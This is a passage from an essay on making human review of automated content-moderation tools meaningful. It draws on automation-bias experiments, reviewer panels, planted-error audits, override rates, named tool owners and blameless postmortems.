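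The aid failed to report six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six. They guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, so overrating the aid doesn't explain why they followed it. Warning moderators that a tool makes mistakes may therefore do little to make them check it.

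Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used a similar task to test a remedy. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part of it. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, found something similar with 52 students identifying enemies in simulated combat. Students with an aid that was right 60 percent of the time made more errors than those with one that was right 80 percent of the time, but the difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable.

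The result for professionals is less encouraging. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator for *Automation Bias*, telling the pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Moderators might resemble the pilots, since auditors already check their work.

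The kind of accountability probably matters. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, cites a review that found accountability helps most when people learn before they decide that they will be held accountable, and don't know the views of the person they will answer to. A moderator who knows her auditor usually sides with the tool can satisfy him by agreeing with it. An interviewer who asks what she saw in the clip, without revealing the tool's score or his own opinion, gives her a better reason to watch it.

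Wilkins also points out that a researcher was present as an authority figure in the earlier experiments. In his own experiment, 40 people played a game with an automated partner, with no such figure present. Half expected an interview, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups' scores differed, but the people expecting an interview didn't report feeling significantly better prepared to justify their decisions. Nobody knows how long such effects last, which matters for a moderator who will do the job for years.

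Interviews cost little if a supervisor samples. Ten decisions a week at three minutes each take half an hour.

### Panels for cases that divide moderators

Careful reviewers disagree about some posts, so the outcome for the user can depend on who happens to open the case. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built *Venire*, a system for volunteer Reddit moderators that sends such cases to several people. A model learns from the moderation log how each moderator tends to decide. It suggests a panel when it predicts that the team would split, or that most colleagues would disagree with a decision a moderator has just entered. Panel members can't see the other votes until they have cast their own, and the majority decides.

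Koshy and colleagues simulated this on two sets of comments that several people had already labelled, measuring how often the final decision matched the majority of all the labellers. In a large set of toxicity ratings, sending just over 30 percent of cases to a panel achieved nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. In a smaller set, where 34 online workers applied a real subreddit's rule against rudeness, about 60 percent of cases had to go to a panel to achieve that.

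The best cases to send to two more reviewers were those in which the first reviewer's decision differed from the predicted majority, which weren't necessarily the most divisive cases. If only one in ten reviewers share her view, the next two will both outvote her 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If four in ten share it, they will both outvote her only 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so the extra votes often confirm a minority decision.

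Panels add work and delay. If a third of panels need a tie-breaking vote, sending 30 of 100 cases to panels brings the total to 140 reviews, and sending 60 brings it to 180. One moderator said that after three days a post is gone and the answer no longer matters.

Six moderators tried the finished system on real comments. Most used the predictions to decide whether to call a panel, and two deliberately reached their own decision before looking. But one said that when she was unsure and the model's prediction had high confidence, "I would probably just go with what the model predicts". In that case no panel would meet, and her agreement would be logged as a human judgement. Hiding the prediction until she has voted would fix this.

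A panel also can't correct a mistake that its members share. Three moderators who don't read Maghrebi Arabic will misjudge the Casablanca caption more consistently than one. A second person isn't automatically a check on the tool either. Skitka also tested two-person crews, and they followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone. Panel members should therefore vote without seeing the tool's score, and the log should keep each vote so that the decision can be traced to the people who made it.

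### What a 2 percent override rate means

Managers who want to know whether reviewers are checking the tool's flags often start with the override rate, the share of flags that reviewers reject. In an invented example, two teams each handle 1,000 flags and reject 20.

| | Excellent tool, careful reviewers | Poor tool, absent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags among the 1,000 | 20 | 170 |
| Flags rejected | 20 | 20 |
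| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong flags among those rejected | 18 | About 3 |
| Planted errors rejected, out of 50 | 45 | 1 |

A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell the careful team from the inattentive one. The careful reviewers have caught 18 of the tool's 20 mistakes. The inattentive reviewers override the tool on one post in 50 without looking, and let through about 167 wrongful removals.

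The last row distinguishes the careful team from the absent one. The company takes 50 posts that experts have agreed are permitted, attaches false flags and mixes them into each team's queue. The careful team rejects 45 of these flags and the absent team rejects one. The result also helps estimate how many mistakes the tool makes. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the planted errors and correctly reject 18 of the tool's own flags, the tool probably made about 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 mistakes, provided that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The absent team's overrides don't help with this estimate, because its members reject right and wrong flags at the same rate.

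Skitka's experiment worked in much the same way, with six wrong instructions among 100 events. Regulators have begun to recommend the method too. *Human review*, part of the auditing advice from Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, proposes "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information. Spatola wants government agencies to test whether people can still detect a model's failures after repeated exposure to it.

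Adding 50 planted posts to 1,000 flags gives reviewers 5 percent more work, and convincing posts are hard to make. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, studied 13 online communities and found that moderators commonly checked a poster's profile, history and neighbouring threads before removing anything, so a planted post without a believable history would stand out. The company also has to make sure that a failed test doesn't delete a real person's post.

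Small samples are a poor basis for disciplining a reviewer. Someone who catches 80 percent of errors will, by chance, miss at least two out of five planted ones about a quarter of the time. Results are more informative for a whole team, especially if the company varies the working conditions. If reviewers catch 20 percent of planted errors with ten seconds per post and 85 percent with 40 seconds, the quota is the problem, and the person who set it should have to explain it.

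Planted flags can't show what the tool fails to flag, so somebody also has to review a random sample of posts from outside the queue. Skitka's students did far worse with an aid than without one at catching what the aid had missed.

### Written reasons and public logs

A written reason gives the user something to challenge and gives the person handling an appeal something to consider besides the tool's score. Meta had no such record for the Urdu news report. But Sekwenz and colleagues found that people can write plausible reasons for following bad advice. A useful reason therefore mentions something the tool didn't supply, such as what the caption says.

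Writing a one-sentence reason takes perhaps 15 seconds, or almost four hours over 900 videos. Companies will be tempted to require reasons only for overrides, and the ICO does advise logging overrides and the considerations behind them. But if confirming a flag takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation, reviewers have another incentive to confirm. Requiring reasons for a random sample of confirmations and rejections, and for every decision on appeal, would be better.

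Wikipedia goes further by making the log public. An article's history shows each revert, who made it and usually a short explanation. This record helped get de Laat's mistaken revert undone. The case shows that a public record lets people object, but not how many mistakes it prevents.

A commercial platform can't simply copy this. Publishing a removed video would defeat the purpose of removing it, and naming the moderator who made an unpopular decision could expose her to harassment. The platform could instead give each reviewer a code that users can cite in complaints, and publish the error and appeal rates for each tool, language and threshold.

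### A named owner for each tool and threshold

Those published figures need to reach somebody who can act on them. A company can appoint an owner for each tool and threshold, with the power to change or suspend it and a duty to investigate after certain events, such as a run of successful appeals. This repairs the feedback link that Davies wants to rebuild.

Nobody seems to have tested named owners experimentally. The case for them rests on examples such as Wikipedia's bots, which have named operators, and the Colombian cartoon, which stayed in Meta's picture bank despite repeated successful appeals. Ownership also slows changes down and has to be reassigned whenever an owner leaves. If the owner is a junior employee who needs three signatures to change a threshold, the company has created another moral crumple zone, in which someone takes the blame for a system they have little power to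 change.

### Reviewing mistakes without blame

Owners and moderators will hide mistakes if the consequences of admitting them are too severe. Martin Sústrik, a former Google engineer, makes this argument in *Accountability sinks*, the essay that reprints Davies's story of the bumped passenger. He thinks limiting accountability is often "exactly the thing you want". Academic tenure, for example, lets researchers pursue risky ideas without justifying each failure.

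Sústrik's strongest example is a crash at Los Angeles International Airport on 1 February 1991. An air traffic controller cleared a jet to land on a runway where she had told a small commuter plane to wait, and 35 people died. After her supervisors took her off duty, she went back to the tower and told them which plane she believed the jet had hit. Nobody punished her. She later gave investigators a full account, and they also examined the tower's faulty radar, poor visibility and distracting extra duties. Sústrik argues that fixing such problems does far more for safety than firing an average controller, whose replacement would face the same conditions.

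At Google, Sústrik helped keep Gmail running. Gmail's engineers answered for whether the service worked, but could choose how to fix it. After an outage they wrote a blameless postmortem, a report in which they explained the causes and assumed everybody had meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew. Wagner would extend aviation's "just culture" to reviewers. This approach is slightly stricter because it still allows punishment for gross negligence and wilful violations.

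Readers of the essay objected that some people really are malicious or reckless, and that an investigator who assumes good intentions may not find them. Sústrik agreed that relaxing accountability makes no sense against an adversary. Moderation has a milder version of this problem, because a contractor whose fee depends on accuracy has a reason to hide its errors even if its moderators don't. Moderators who report mistakes can therefore be protected, while someone independent of the contractor runs the tests.

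Another reader observed that several of Sústrik's examples involve people who took responsibility, which is the opposite of an accountability sink. The controller was one of them. She was answerable without being accountable, in Shoemaker's terms, because she escaped punishment but answered for what she had done more fully than most people who are punished.

An organisation can likewise spare its moderator punishment and still explain the decision to the user and take her questions. It could tell the woman in Casablanca that its software had misclassified her clip, that a moderator with ten seconds to look at it had confirmed the flag, and that the manager of that queue had since raised the limit to 40 seconds. She would learn which decision went wrong and the role of the person who changed it, without anyone being personally blamed.

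### When review is only for show

A company could adopt most of these practices and still only make a bad system look well supervised. Green's criticism of mandatory oversight applies here too, because each practice can become another reason to trust a tool that nobody is really checking. Wagner gives the example of the human driver in a partly self-driving car. Drivers need around ten seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too long for most emergencies. He argues that the driver is there to reassure the public and to be liable after a crash.

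The same process can also include both real and nominal review. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with one click because of a low automated score. The company can truthfully say that a manager made both decisions.

Several of these practices are easy to fake. A hurried moderator can enter a guess before she sees the tool's score and have a language model write her reasons. A panel can consist of three people who glance at the same label. Arguments for both sides don't help a reviewer who doesn't read them, and an interview about her decisions is worthless if the interviewer only wants to hear that she followed procedure. These practices help people who already have time and authority, but adopting them doesn't show that a company has given reviewers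 either.

Planted errors are a better check because they can produce a result that embarrasses the company. They work only if someone outside the team chooses the posts, and the company publishes the results and commits in advance to what will happen after a failure. For example, it might promise that if reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors in a language, it will stop describing removals in that language as human-reviewed, and the owner will have to change the quota or the threshold within a month. Random samples that reviewers judge without seeing the score can also embarrass the company if outsiders can check them. Public logs can do so to a lesser extent, because users can find mistakes only among the decisions the company chooses to show.

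Naming an owner is useful only if she can make such changes, and her record would soon show whether she can. If the planted errors keep getting through and the quota stays at ten seconds, either she has chosen to keep it or someone above her has refused to let her change it. Whoever made that decision should answer for the next clip.
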